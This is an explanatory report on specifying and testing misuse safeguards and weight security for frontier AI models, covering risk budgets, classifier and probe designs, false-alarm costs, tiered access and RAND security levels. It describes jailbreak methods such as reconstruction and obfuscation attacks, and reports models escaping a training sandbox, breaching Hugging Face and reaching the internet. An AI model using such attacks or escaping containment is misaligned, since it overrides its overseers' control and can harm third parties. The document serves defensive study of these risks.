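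The reworded requirement still isn't ready for testing because it would require the safeguards to stop everyone indefinitely. The institute advises developers to add the threat actors they are considering and their assumptions. For the fictional model, one assumption would be that nobody has stolen the weights. The institute's process doesn't cover safeguards against theft, so a developer that follows it still needs separate requirements for protecting the weights.

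The safeguards plan can include measures that block harmful behaviour within the system, measures that keep attackers from getting access, and measures that keep the other two effective over time. The last group is easy to forget when writing launch requirements. A filter that passes in March may fail in June because someone published a new jailbreak, so a requirement should set dates for both the first test and the next one. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, presents the process as a plan for rigorous evaluation, and the institute provides a template of questions for developers to answer.

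The institute also wants outsiders to gather evidence or assess the developer's own, which requires precise claims. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four claims to Apollo Research, one of four organisations it had chosen to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Zvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not reward models for subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

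The claim about internal use is fairly clear because one confirmed attempt would disprove it. "Detectable" is vaguer. A monitor that caught half of all subversive reasoning would make it detectable in some sense, but nobody would want to rely on that monitor alone. Apollo plans to publish its methods and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess, which may show where a claim needs a number.

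### The Common Criteria

Security engineers have been writing this kind of argument since the 1990s. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, requires a vendor to describe the threats to the product, any security policies it must follow, and the assumptions about where and how customers will use it. The vendor then sets security objectives that counter the threats and selects detailed requirements, mostly from a standard catalogue, to achieve those objectives.

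For a storage system that holds model weights, one threat is that a thief with a stolen password reads the files. The corresponding objective is that only authorised staff can read them. The requirements might be that the system checks a physical security key as well as a password, refuses access by default, and records every attempt.

The vendor must also show that every threat has an objective that counters it, and that every objective has requirements that achieve it. A requirement that serves no objective doesn't belong in the document. The fictional team could check its own table the same way. If it proposes an expensive filter but can't name the pathway that the filter blocks, it should probably spend the money elsewhere.

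OpenAI and the AI Security Institute keep much of this chain. OpenAI's pathways resemble threats, its claims resemble objectives, and its Safeguards Report maps each pathway to the safeguards and security controls that address it. The institute also asks for assumptions, as in the Common Criteria. Neither has a catalogue of detailed requirements like the one in the Common Criteria, so each developer writes its own and outsiders have trouble comparing them.

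The Common Criteria also separate what a product must do from assurance, which is how thoroughly someone must check that it does it. Evaluators can use seven standard assurance levels, from basic functional testing to formal, mathematical verification of the design. Evaluators also grade attackers by factors such as the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product that an attack would take. Suppose two AI developers both report that their filter misses 1% of attacks, but one had its own staff try 100 known jailbreaks, while the other paid outside experts to spend three months inventing new ones. The second developer has much better assurance.

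A high assurance level can still mislead if the vendor listed only a few easy threats. The standard's chain of reasoning carries over to AI more easily than its certification, which fits some AI safeguards badly. An evaluator can compare an access system with its design and check that it refuses access by default, but a model's refusals come from training, and no design document specifies how it will respond to each of the millions of ways to phrase a request. A certificate also covers a particular version of a product, whereas AI developers may update a model or its filters every few weeks.

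### Required outcomes and prescribed controls

A requirement can specify an outcome that an attacker must fail to achieve, as in "withstand this attacker for this much effort", or a control that the developer must use, as in "two people must approve". OpenAI specifies outcomes for misuse and misalignment, where it makes claims about what a user or a model can't achieve. For security it mostly prescribes practices, including multi-factor authentication, staff on call around the clock, and approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure.

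Prescribed controls are easy to check. An auditor can count the changes in the log that only one person approved. These controls also work against attackers whom nobody knows how to imitate in a test. A developer can hire people to look for jailbreaks, but it can't easily hire a team with the resources and patience of a foreign intelligence service. If its test is too easy and someone steals the weights, the developer can't recover them.

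A company can follow a control exactly and be no more secure. If the second approver clicks "yes" on everything, the log still shows full compliance. A fixed list also discourages engineers from adopting something better, which is why Anthropic stopped specifying lists of controls for future models.

Outcome requirements let engineers choose the method and are more directly tied to the harm. But they cost more to test, and a test result only applies to attackers about as capable as the testers. They are most useful against jailbreaks, because developers can run many realistic attacks cheaply and fix the weaknesses they find.

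For the weights, a team should probably set both an outcome requirement, such as that no employee acting alone can copy them, and a control requirement, such as two approvals for access. To see whether the approvals help, testers could submit improper requests and count how many get through. If approvers accept three out of ten, the company has met the control requirement but not the outcome requirement.

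OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring rules combine the two forms and show how much the wording matters. For models at least as capable as its Sol model, the company requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

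These rules have a scope, a measure and a time limit, which makes them much easier to test than "effective monitoring". OpenAI estimates that following them takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. However, the 30 minutes for an alert begin when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, so a system that overlooked an attack for two days and then raised the alarm promptly would meet the target. A stricter requirement would measure the time from when the model first did something it shouldn't.

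OpenAI measured time this way when it replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like.

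In September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. OpenAI's system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring worked, by OpenAI's account, but the containment had failed. A developer with only a monitoring requirement could have counted the incident as a success.

### A risk budget

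The thresholds in the fictional table still need a justification. A developer can derive them from a risk budget by deciding how much harm it is prepared to accept, then working out how well the safeguards must perform to stay within that limit.

Suppose 200 groups a year make a serious attempt to cause the harm with the model's help. Without safeguards, the model raises each group's chance of success by one percentage point. The expected number of extra harmful events is then 200 × 0.01 = 2 a year. If the developer will accept no more than 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years on average, its safeguards can fail against at most 1% of the attempts, since 2 × 0.01 = 0.02.

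The developer has two layers of protection. The model refuses dangerous requests, and a classifier checks its answers. Each layer fails against 10% of attempts. The combined failure rate is 10% × 10% = 1%, exactly what the budget requires, only if the failures are independent. Independence means that an attempt that gets past the refusals is no more likely than any other to get past the classifier.

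They often won't be independent. An attacker who disguises a request as a harmless programming exercise may fool both layers with the same trick. If the classifier misses half of the attempts that get past the refusals, the combined failure rate is 10% × 50% = 5%. For every 1,000 attempts, the two cases look like this:

| | Independent failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that get past the refusals | 100 | 100 |
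| Attempts that the classifier would miss if tested alone | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts that get past both | 10 | 50 |
| Combined failure rate | 1% | 5% |
| Expected extra events a year | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Separate tests would give the same results in both cases. The classifier misses 100 of 1,000 attempts, so it passes a 10% threshold even when the system lets through five times as much harm as the budget allows. The developer should instead require the classifier to catch at least 90% of the attempts that get past the refusals. Alternatively, it could improve the refusals until they fail only 2% of the time, because 2% × 50% is also 1%.

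The team must also define an attempt. In this budget, an attempt is everything one group does in pursuit of one attack. If the 1% failure rate applied to each message instead, a group that sent 69 independent messages would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the filters. This is a strong reason to detect and ban persistent attackers, even when the filters stop nearly every message.

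The inputs to a risk budget are mostly guesses. If there were actually 400 attempts a year and the model raised the chance of success by three percentage points, the developer should expect 12 extra events a year without safeguards. Safeguards with a 1% failure rate would then leave 0.12 expected events, six times the target of 0.02. The budget also counts every event equally, although one attack may be far worse than another. The expected number of events isn't a reliable forecast, but the calculation shows which assumptions the requirement depends on, and anyone who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate. Someone also has to choose the target, and that should be the people who accept the residual risk, because it is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

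### How much assurance is enough

OpenAI publishes no such target, and critics noticed this early. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the second version of the framework in April 2025 and promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimising a risk means in practice. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman agreed that the new version was clearly better than the old one. But he argued that its sections on safeguards say almost nothing about the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

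Stein-Perlman objects that a developer could apply the phrase "sufficiently minimize" to any model, however dangerous, without learning what to do. The capability thresholds have a similar problem. OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes a model that helps novices create a known threat, but he points out that this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. Those two cases would lead to very different results under a risk budget.

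Stein-Perlman also worries that a team might need too little evidence. Since it can rely on one claim for each pathway, it could argue that a model is safe because its values are good, and support this with tests of its behaviour. But a model with bad values might subvert its safeguards so rarely that it never does so during a test. Stein-Perlman also doubts OpenAI's suggestion that developers look at how common jailbreaks have been in earlier deployments. That record may be informative if the danger comes from a hundred groups and a few successes would be tolerable, but it is weak evidence about a single skilled team working on a new model if one success would be a catastrophe.

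For security, he wants OpenAI to name the attackers it plans to withstand and those it doesn't. He would also like external audits, or at least statements that competent testers tried a particular attack and failed. These requests are reasonable, and most don't require a numerical estimate of catastrophic risk. The fictional table already has that kind of information in its attacker and test columns. A developer might have to withhold some details from the public but could still show them to an auditor.

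Developers have a serious case for relying on judgement. OpenAI says that many of the safeguard techniques in its framework need further research, and that its examples aren't a definitive checklist. It also treats whether a model has reached a threshold as a holistic judgement that considers how reliable the tests are, which a fixed score can't do. If testers discover that a model recognised the test and behaved unusually well, the people deciding should be free to discount a passing result.

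OpenAI also doubts that it can match the rigour of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they were difficult to make as rigorous for AI because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Aircraft engineers can use decades of records on how often a part fails, but AI developers have almost no history for a model more capable than any before it.

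This is a good argument against treating the 0.02 in a risk budget like a measured failure rate for an aircraft part, but a weaker one against stating the attacker, the effort and the minimum result before testing begins. A developer that sets a minimum can still hold back a model that passes if other evidence looks bad, but it can't quietly lower the standard when a model fails. OpenAI has already shown with its 30-minute limits that it can put numbers on safeguards and revise them later.

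The AI Security Institute asks which measures of a safeguard's efficacy developers should use, and which thresholds would suit a given level of risk. With several collaborators, it wrote an example safety case for misuse safeguards, which lays out one way to argue that a model's safeguards reduce the risk enough. If developers could agree on thresholds, outsiders could see why a model passed or failed.

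OpenAI now supports more common standards, at least in principle. In September 2026 it called for international standards with agreed baselines for the rigour of safeguards, as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human capabilities. Developers would show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested basing common benchmarks partly on perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

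A shared measure like this could help developers agree on when a new requirement begins to apply. They would still need to decide how often a monitor may miss a dangerous action, and how hard someone must try to deceive the monitor before developers can call it reliable. Eight days before the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before crossing each threshold. Developers would need to set numerical targets for those improvements too.

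## Choosing safeguards against misuse by users

A developer can address a misuse requirement with any of the three claims in OpenAI's framework. It can claim that users can't obtain dangerous help (robustness), that it will catch users before they do too much harm (usage monitoring), or that it gives access only to people who won't use the help for harm (trust-based access). Each claim depends on different measures, which attackers defeat in different ways.

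| Claim | Measure | How it works | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests | Jailbreaks |
| Robustness | Removing dangerous training data | The model never learns the material | Users who supply the material themselves |
| Robustness | Blocking classifiers | A separate model scores each request and answer, and stops the harmful ones | Disguised requests and answers |
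| Usage monitoring | Offline classifiers and investigators | Software and staff look for patterns across many requests | Harm that happens faster than the review |
| Usage monitoring | Account enforcement | The developer bans offenders and may alert the police | New accounts |
| Trust-based access | Identity checks | The developer ties each account to a real person or organisation | Stolen logins and false documents |
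| Trust-based access | Tiered access | Vetted users get more capability or fewer filters | A dangerous person at a trusted customer |

OpenAI lists automatic blocking under usage monitoring. It appears under robustness here because a block that stops an answer before the user can read it has the same effect as a refusal.

### How the threat model picks among them

Blocking makes most sense in biology. A user can keep a detailed answer, so banning them an hour later doesn't undo the help. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that robust defences are harder to build against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, and that there may be no early signs of an attack. Few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a narrow filter can avoid affecting most of them.

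The more answers an attacker needs, the less reliable the filter has to be. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which a weapon takes several steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, a figure they took from their most successful red-teamer. If vague answers are useless and the chances are independent, an attacker who needs one answer succeeds 60% of the time, while one who needs ten succeeds 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰).

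The chances of getting each answer probably aren't independent, since a universal jailbreak that gets one answer is likely to get most of the others. This is a good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic does. The company expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that a novice might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help. Anthropic's protection is weaker against that threat. If one complete answer is enough to cause the harm, a filter that misses even a few requests may be inadequate.

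Cybersecurity is different because so many of the requests are legitimate. A program's owner and a thief could both ask a model to "find the security flaw in this program." A classifier that uses only the request can't distinguish them, and blocking both would leave the owner with an unrepaired flaw. An AI developer gains more from checking who users are and monitoring what they do next.

Many attacks take several stages, which gives investigators time to notice them. If a model can carry out a whole attack in minutes, investigators no longer have that time, and the developer has to block the most dangerous requests or allow them only from verified users.

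The case for monitoring is even stronger for influence operations, because a single post may look like an ordinary political opinion and the harm comes from thousands of posts under false names. OpenAI also favours monitoring for these campaigns.

### Refusals and missing knowledge

Developers usually begin with refusal training, in which they reward the model for declining dangerous requests. They can strengthen it by training on known jailbreaks or by having the model reason about a request before answering. However, Anthropic says widely known universal jailbreaks still get around the refusals of most AI models.

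Sharma and colleagues measured how much protection refusal training added against people trying to defeat it. They ran a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme against several versions of the system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without refusal training and about 14% against a model with it. Adding a classifier on the user's input cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second classifier on the output cut it to 0.5%.

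Even the unrestricted model had a low rate, probably because many red-teamers had reworded the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. The sample is also weak evidence about users who ask plainly and give up when the model refuses. But against determined attackers, the classifiers provided most of the protection.

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering documents out of the training data or by "unlearning", which alters a trained model to remove what it has learned. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model doesn't have. Both methods should work best for specialised facts, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, and much less well for hacking, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software already has many of the necessary skills. They also take the knowledge away from legitimate researchers, and a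 user might restore some of it by pasting a scientific paper into the conversation. OpenAI lists both methods in its framework but gives no results for them.

### How the classifiers improved

The early classifiers that withstood Anthropic's invited red-teamers blocked about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chat service. Sharma and colleagues wrote a much longer list of permitted topics, adjusted the scores at which the classifiers blocked, and used a smaller model to run them. With these changes, a system covering the same kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic. The separate version for chemical weapons added even fewer refusals, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

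The 2025 design checked the user's message and the model's answer separately. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that exploited this. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as a long computer program, and tells the model to reassemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that checks only the answer may not identify it as harmful.

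These tricks can make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, and its score fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The size of the gap between the two attacks worried the team because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that weakened the model less.

Anthropic's first improvement was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool than the older pair of classifiers but cost 50% more to run. To save money, the team put a cheaper classifier in front of it to check all traffic and pass on about 10%. The first classifier can flag exchanges on weak evidence because the second makes the decision, so a false alarm only uses some extra computing time. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first checks for a topic such as biology, while Anthropic's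 checks for signs of a jailbreak.

The final version replaced the cheap classifier with a probe on the model's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model, the team estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

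Training the probe was harder because each training example had one label for the whole exchange, and harmful answers often begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would have taught the probe to flag these harmless openings. The team therefore gave most weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, so the probe could still score the opening as harmless. This weighting also heavily penalised high scores in harmless exchanges. During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't make an answer look harmful.

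When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier examines it, and the system combines their scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. The combination worked better than either alone. The probe's scores matched the separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. In the risk budget, two layers that missed the same attacks let through five times as much harm as two independent layers. A developer choosing a second layer should therefore check which attacks it catches that the first misses, as well as how well it performs overall.

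Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
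| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The four designs' vulnerability rates are based on only 13, two, five and one discoveries, so the differences among the last three could easily be chance, and the designs didn't all protect the same model. The probe system didn't have the best refusal rate, but it was at least competitive on both vulnerabilities and refusals at about an eighth of the cost of the next cheapest design, which makes it much easier to run on every request.

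### What false alarms cost

A refusal rate of a fraction of a percent sounds negligible, but harmful requests may be much rarer still. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It then catches 95 harmful requests and misses five, while flagging 9,999,900 × 0.005, or about 50,000, harmless ones. The share of flagged requests that are harmful is:

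95 ÷ (95 + 50,000) ≈ 0.19%

Only about one flag in 527 is correct, even though the classifier is right about more than 99% of all requests. A lower false positive rate improves this considerably:

| False positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 95 | 0.19% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

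The middle row has about the same refusal rate as Anthropic's probe system, which sent roughly 5.5% of traffic to its second stage and refused 0.05% of all traffic. At 10 million requests a day, such a system would check about 550,000 requests a second time and refuse 5,000. In this example, about 98% of the refusals would still be mistakes.

Raising the detection rate can mean flagging many more harmless requests. If the service could detect 99% of harmful requests by letting its false positive rate rise from 0.5% to 1%, it would catch four more harmful requests a day and flag another 50,000 harmless ones, or 12,500 for each additional harmful request caught.

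Human review of every flag would be impractical at the original rate. At five minutes each, 50,095 flags would take about 4,175 hours, or a full day's work for 522 people. Reviewers would spend about 44 hours per harmful request found, and would probably start clicking "harmless" out of habit. Review would also come too late to stop an answer about biology unless every flagged user had to wait for it.

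Automatic blocking is fast and cheap, and a wrongly blocked user can usually rephrase the question or ask for an exemption. Blocking is worthwhile if preventing one harmful answer outweighs the harm of about 526 mistaken refusals. If each mistaken refusal costs a user the equivalent of $1, a harmful request must have an expected harm of more than about $526 to justify blocking. The expected harm from a serious request for help with a biological weapon could easily exceed that. The expected harm from a request for a program that lists the open connections on a computer network probably wouldn't, because administrators use such programs every day and attackers can get them elsewhere.

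The penalty should also be mild when the evidence is weak. When only one flag in 527 is correct, a developer might reasonably block a single answer automatically, but it shouldn't close an account because of one flag.

False alarms are also more common in some subjects than in others. If 40,000 of the 50,000 false alarms came from 200,000 daily questions about biology, the service would wrongly refuse one in five of those questions, compared with one in 200 across the whole service. A developer that reports only the average can therefore miss a serious problem for one profession. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

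### Accounts and identity checks

Human review becomes much more useful when investigators look at accounts instead of single requests. Suppose the 10 million daily requests come from 500,000 people who each send 20 a day. Over 30 days, 60 attackers each send 50 harmful requests, which matches the earlier rate of 100 a day. An attacker averages almost 48 flags in that time, while an ordinary user averages three from 600 requests.

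If investigators review only accounts with ten or more flags, they will see nearly all of the attackers and, provided false alarms occur at random, roughly 530 innocent users. About one in ten of these 590 accounts belongs to an attacker, and a small team can examine them all in a month. The developer can reserve bans and police reports for cases that a person has checked.

In practice, false alarms would be less random, so a virologist doing legitimate work might collect ten in a morning. An attacker could also spread 50 requests over ten accounts and collect about five flags on each. Bans and flag counts depend on new accounts being hard to get, which is one purpose of identity checks. OpenAI also suggests measuring how quickly staff act, since monitoring works only if they intervene before the harm becomes unacceptable.

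Identity checks make users traceable and let the developer consider whether a user's work explains their requests. For example, a hospital's security team has an obvious reason to look for flaws in the hospital's software, but not in the software of an unrelated bank. Passing these checks doesn't establish that a user has good intentions.

Tiered access uses this information to give different people different capabilities. Anyone might be able to ask the fictional cyber model to explain a flaw or help repair it. Verified security workers could ask it to show that a flaw is exploitable, and a few vetted firms could have it test whole networks they have permission to attack. The developer could start with a small group and admit more users if it found little abuse while monitoring them.

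Anthropic uses tiers for biology too, because its classifiers block answers that some legitimate researchers need. Anthropic says that to be exempt from the classifiers, an organisation must have an established relationship with the company, show that it is legitimate, meet basic security requirements and have a record of following the rules. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt users and can turn the classifiers back on for them.

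In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. A few hundred other users had them, not counting a government product on classified networks. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions in large organisations to individual employees who need them rather than to the whole organisation.

That was a sensible change because every exemption is a possible way around the filters. If each exempt user had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing a login to someone dangerous, 10,000 exemptions would lead to one such loss a year on average. Anthropic looks for leaked API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. It considers abuse of an exemption "unlikely, though not implausible", and expects to grant more exemptions over time.

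A developer can also give trusted users a different version of the model, but this is harder to control precisely than switching off a separate classifier for one subject, which doesn't change how the model responds to everything else. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to refuse less often in classified government work. In tests, it sometimes cooperated with kinds of misuse that Anthropic hadn't meant to allow.

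### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its ASL-3 deployment standard required the model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its weapons-related abilities. The company decided that it couldn't set a meaningful number for this. Anthropic instead took the standard to mean that it must identify the likeliest paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It chose six measures:

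- Classifiers blocked dangerous answers as the model produced them. At first they covered only biological weapons.
- Slower, more powerful classifiers looked for jailbreaks in past conversations.
- Staff vetted users who needed exemptions.
- A bug bounty paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.
- Outside firms watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen logins.
- Staff prepared ways to repair the classifiers quickly after someone found a weakness.

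The classifiers were the main obstacle to misuse, and most of the other measures helped Anthropic find out when the classifiers failed. Staff could repair a classifier by having a language model write many variations on a successful attack and training the classifier to recognise them. Anthropic expected that it could often do this in one to ten days, though some attacks would require new defences that took weeks or months.

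Some of the evidence came from a public challenge with eight questions. 339 people got past earlier classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight, taking an average of 50 hours. The answers they obtained were usually less detailed than an unrestricted model's, perhaps because participants moved on as soon as they had passed. But these classifiers guarded against chemical weapons, and Anthropic planned to launch with smaller ones that raised fewer false alarms, warning that the launched system might be less robust.

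Before launch, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. By the time of the later risk report, it knew of no universal jailbreak that had been publicly available since launch. It had received others through the bounty and from outside red-teamers, and had fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped.

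This is encouraging evidence about jailbreaks anyone could find online, but weaker evidence about private ones. Anthropic admits that its outside firms may have failed to access the places where people trade them. The company raised its maximum bounty to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 hackers took part each month. A higher reward makes reporting a jailbreak more attractive than selling it, but it won't tempt someone who wants to use the jailbreak himself.

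Anthropic also gave less priority to searching past conversations because the results weren't "actionable enough". The false-alarm example shows how results can be hard to act on, though Anthropic doesn't say whether false alarms were the reason. Searching less makes successful attacks easier to miss, because past conversations are one of the few places where a developer might see an attack that the attacker never reports.

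Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It applies the ASL-3 safeguards only to its more capable models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only the baseline protections, such as refusal training and a channel for reporting dangerous answers. This approach saves money and avoids unnecessary refusals, but it works only if Anthropic is right that the weaker models can't help much with such weapons.

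### When anyone can download the model

Most of these safeguards work only if the developer runs the model. If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own computers without the classifiers. The developer then can't see their requests, close their accounts or fix a jailbreak in copies they already have. It also can't withdraw the model if it discovers a new danger.

Users who have a model's weights can undo its refusal training by fine-tuning it. Removing dangerous knowledge therefore becomes much more important, because users have to restore that knowledge before they can exploit it. This may take expertise they don't have, though for some subjects a collection of published papers might be enough. A developer that relies on this safeguard should let testers fine-tune the model on such material before release and measure how much of the ability returns.

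OpenAI lists access to the weights as one of the conditions a developer can vary between users. A developer could give the weights to a few vetted organisations and keep some of the benefit of trust-based access, but each organisation would then have to protect its copy from theft.

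## Choosing controls against theft of the model

A thief who copies a model's weights can avoid the developer's safeguards, just like someone who downloads a published model. A release criterion about misuse therefore implies a security requirement for the weights. Without that requirement, the criterion covers only people who use the model through the developer's service.

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays little to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thousand answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost less than $10. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

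In the cyber example, the unguarded model added two harmful events a year, and the developer's risk budget was 0.02 a year. If a thief posted the weights online, all 200 groups could use them. A 1% annual chance of such a theft would use up the whole budget (0.01 × 2 = 0.02), even if the filters on the developer's service were perfect. The expected harm would be higher still, because the copy would remain available in later years.

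RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's report grades security by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise the five levels:

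| Level | Attacks that the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

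The same intelligence service could be an SL4 or an SL5 attacker, depending on how badly it wants the weights. RAND says a system at SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, but is more cautious about SL5, where a system could only "plausibly" be claimed to do so.

To set the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights. The experts then estimated whether each kind of attacker could carry out each attack. The scores are rough averages of their estimates, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, so the levels are informed judgements rather than measurements.

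Most of the later work concerns SL5, the top of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for that level, published on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. It describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The draft covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, and adds to NIST's catalogue of security controls.

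RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 building for running trained models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the security levels to research ideas, which are harder to protect because someone can give one away in a short conversation.

Government standards are less advanced. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) offers a draft analysis of threats and gaps, with basic recommendations. NIST's agenda for a workshop on the subject (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a data centre framework from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. A developer that wants to claim SL3 or SL4 may soon have more detailed guidance to follow, but for now it mostly has to interpret RAND's benchmarks itself.

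### How the frameworks choose an attacker

As of May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered attacks by activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, basic insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm.

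That reasoning works for a threshold about novices and known weapons, because a powerful state already has weapons scientists. It works less well if the stolen model can automate AI research, a capability a state would want very much. It also assumes that the state keeps the weights to itself.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic still has controls on those employees, but it doesn't claim under ASL-3 that the controls will stop them. RAND's SL3 includes insider threats, so SL3 and ASL-3 don't refer to the same protection despite their similar names.

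Google DeepMind recommends a RAND security level for each capability threshold. In the September 2025 version of its framework, it recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that reached the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommended SL3 for a model that substantially accelerated AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. This order makes sense if the main worry is a rival state, but SL2 seems low for a model that could help novices build weapons, since a criminal gang that stole it could sell copies to anyone. Google DeepMind recommends these levels for the whole field, partly because one company's security achieves much less if its competitors' weights are easy to steal.

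Under the EU's Code of Practice, each developer writes a Security Goal that names the attackers its security should withstand. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects given its models' current and near-future capabilities. Developers also have to keep a register of every place that holds the weights, encrypt the weights, limit which people and programs can reach them, screen staff, and bring in outside reviewers. They can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

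The Code makes an exception for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing it. A developer may therefore need less security for an old model once more capable ones are public.

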